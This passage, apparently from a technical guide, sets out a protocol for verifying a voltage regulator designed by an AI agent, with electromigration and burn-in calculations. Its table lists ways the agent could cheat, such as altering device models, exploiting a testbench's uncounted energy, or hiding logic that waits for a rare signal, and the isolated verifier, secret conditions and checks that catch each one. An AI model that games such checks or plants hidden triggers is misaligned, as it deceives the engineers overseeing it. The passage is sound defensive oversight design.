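In the regulator with ten vias, each via carried 3 milliamps, which is 6.25 times the factory's limit of 0.48. By this formula, they would wear out about 39 times as fast as vias at the limit. If the limit allows for ten years at 90 °C, they would last about three months. Raising the temperature to 125 °C, with E at 0.8 electronvolts, speeds up the wear by another factor of about 9.5, so they would fail after about ten days. The regulator has to supply its full current throughout the burn-in, because without a load almost no current would flow through the vias and the test would miss the fault.

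Heat doesn't speed up every fault. A two-week burn-in at any temperature will miss hidden logic that causes a failure only after 10,000 hours of operation. Engineers can rule out such logic, and logic triggered by one rare input, by forbidding memory and digital logic in parts that don't need them. They can also keep some production units running continuously, so that these reach any given number of operating hours before most customers' units do.

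### A protocol for a voltage regulator

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to design a linear regulator that supplies 1.8 volts at up to 30 milliamps from a 3.3-volt supply. An engineer who is not involved in the design first writes the specification, including the permitted loads and temperatures and the start-up behaviour. The engineer puts the transistor models, rule deck, extraction settings and testbenches on an isolated verifier. The design may use only approved transistors, resistors and capacitors, within the ranges their models cover, and may not include digital logic. Every path that carries the load current needs at least one via per 0.48 milliamps, or 63 vias for the full 30 milliamps.

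The agent then works with its own copy of the simulator and gets full reports from the layout checks. It may submit up to five versions. For each one, the verifier extracts the wiring from the layout, simulates the regulator under the same 2,000 secret conditions and returns only "accept" or "reject". A version must pass under all 2,000 conditions. Since the process stops at the first acceptance, at most five different designs could be the accepted one. The regulator's true failure rate in simulation is therefore at most

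ln(5/0.05)/2,000 = 0.23%

at 95% confidence. Five full rounds at three minutes per simulation would take 500 hours on one machine, or about a day on twenty. If the verifier rejects all five versions, the case goes to an engineer.

An accepted version goes through a second vendor's extraction tool and simulator, and any result that differs by more than 5% goes to an engineer. The monitor also checks that the efficiency is no higher than 54.5%. The company then makes a small batch of chips, measures 20 of them across the permitted loads and temperatures, and runs another ten for two weeks at 125 °C and full current.

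| Possible flaw | Measure that addresses it | Action if the measure finds it |
|---|---|---|
| The design works only with a device model that the agent altered | The isolated verifier uses its own models | Reject |
| The output oscillates with some permitted loads | Secret random conditions | Reject, without naming the condition |
| The extraction tool leaves out interference between wires | A second extraction tool | Send to an engineer |
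| The testbench supplies uncounted energy | The efficiency limit | Stop and repair the testbench |
| There are too few vias for the current | The minimum number of vias | Return for revision |
| Hidden logic waits for a rare signal | The ban on digital logic | Reject |
| The transistor models are wrong | Measurements of 20 chips | Correct the models and repeat the simulations |
| Metal wears out early | Burn-in at full current | Stop production and find the cause |
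| The regulator fails after years, by a process that heat does not speed up | Production units that run continuously | Warn customers and replace the part |

If the measurements show that a transistor model is wrong, the engineer also rechecks earlier designs that passed with that model. The verifier draws new secret conditions before the agent submits a revised regulator, because the agent has already received answers based on the old ones.
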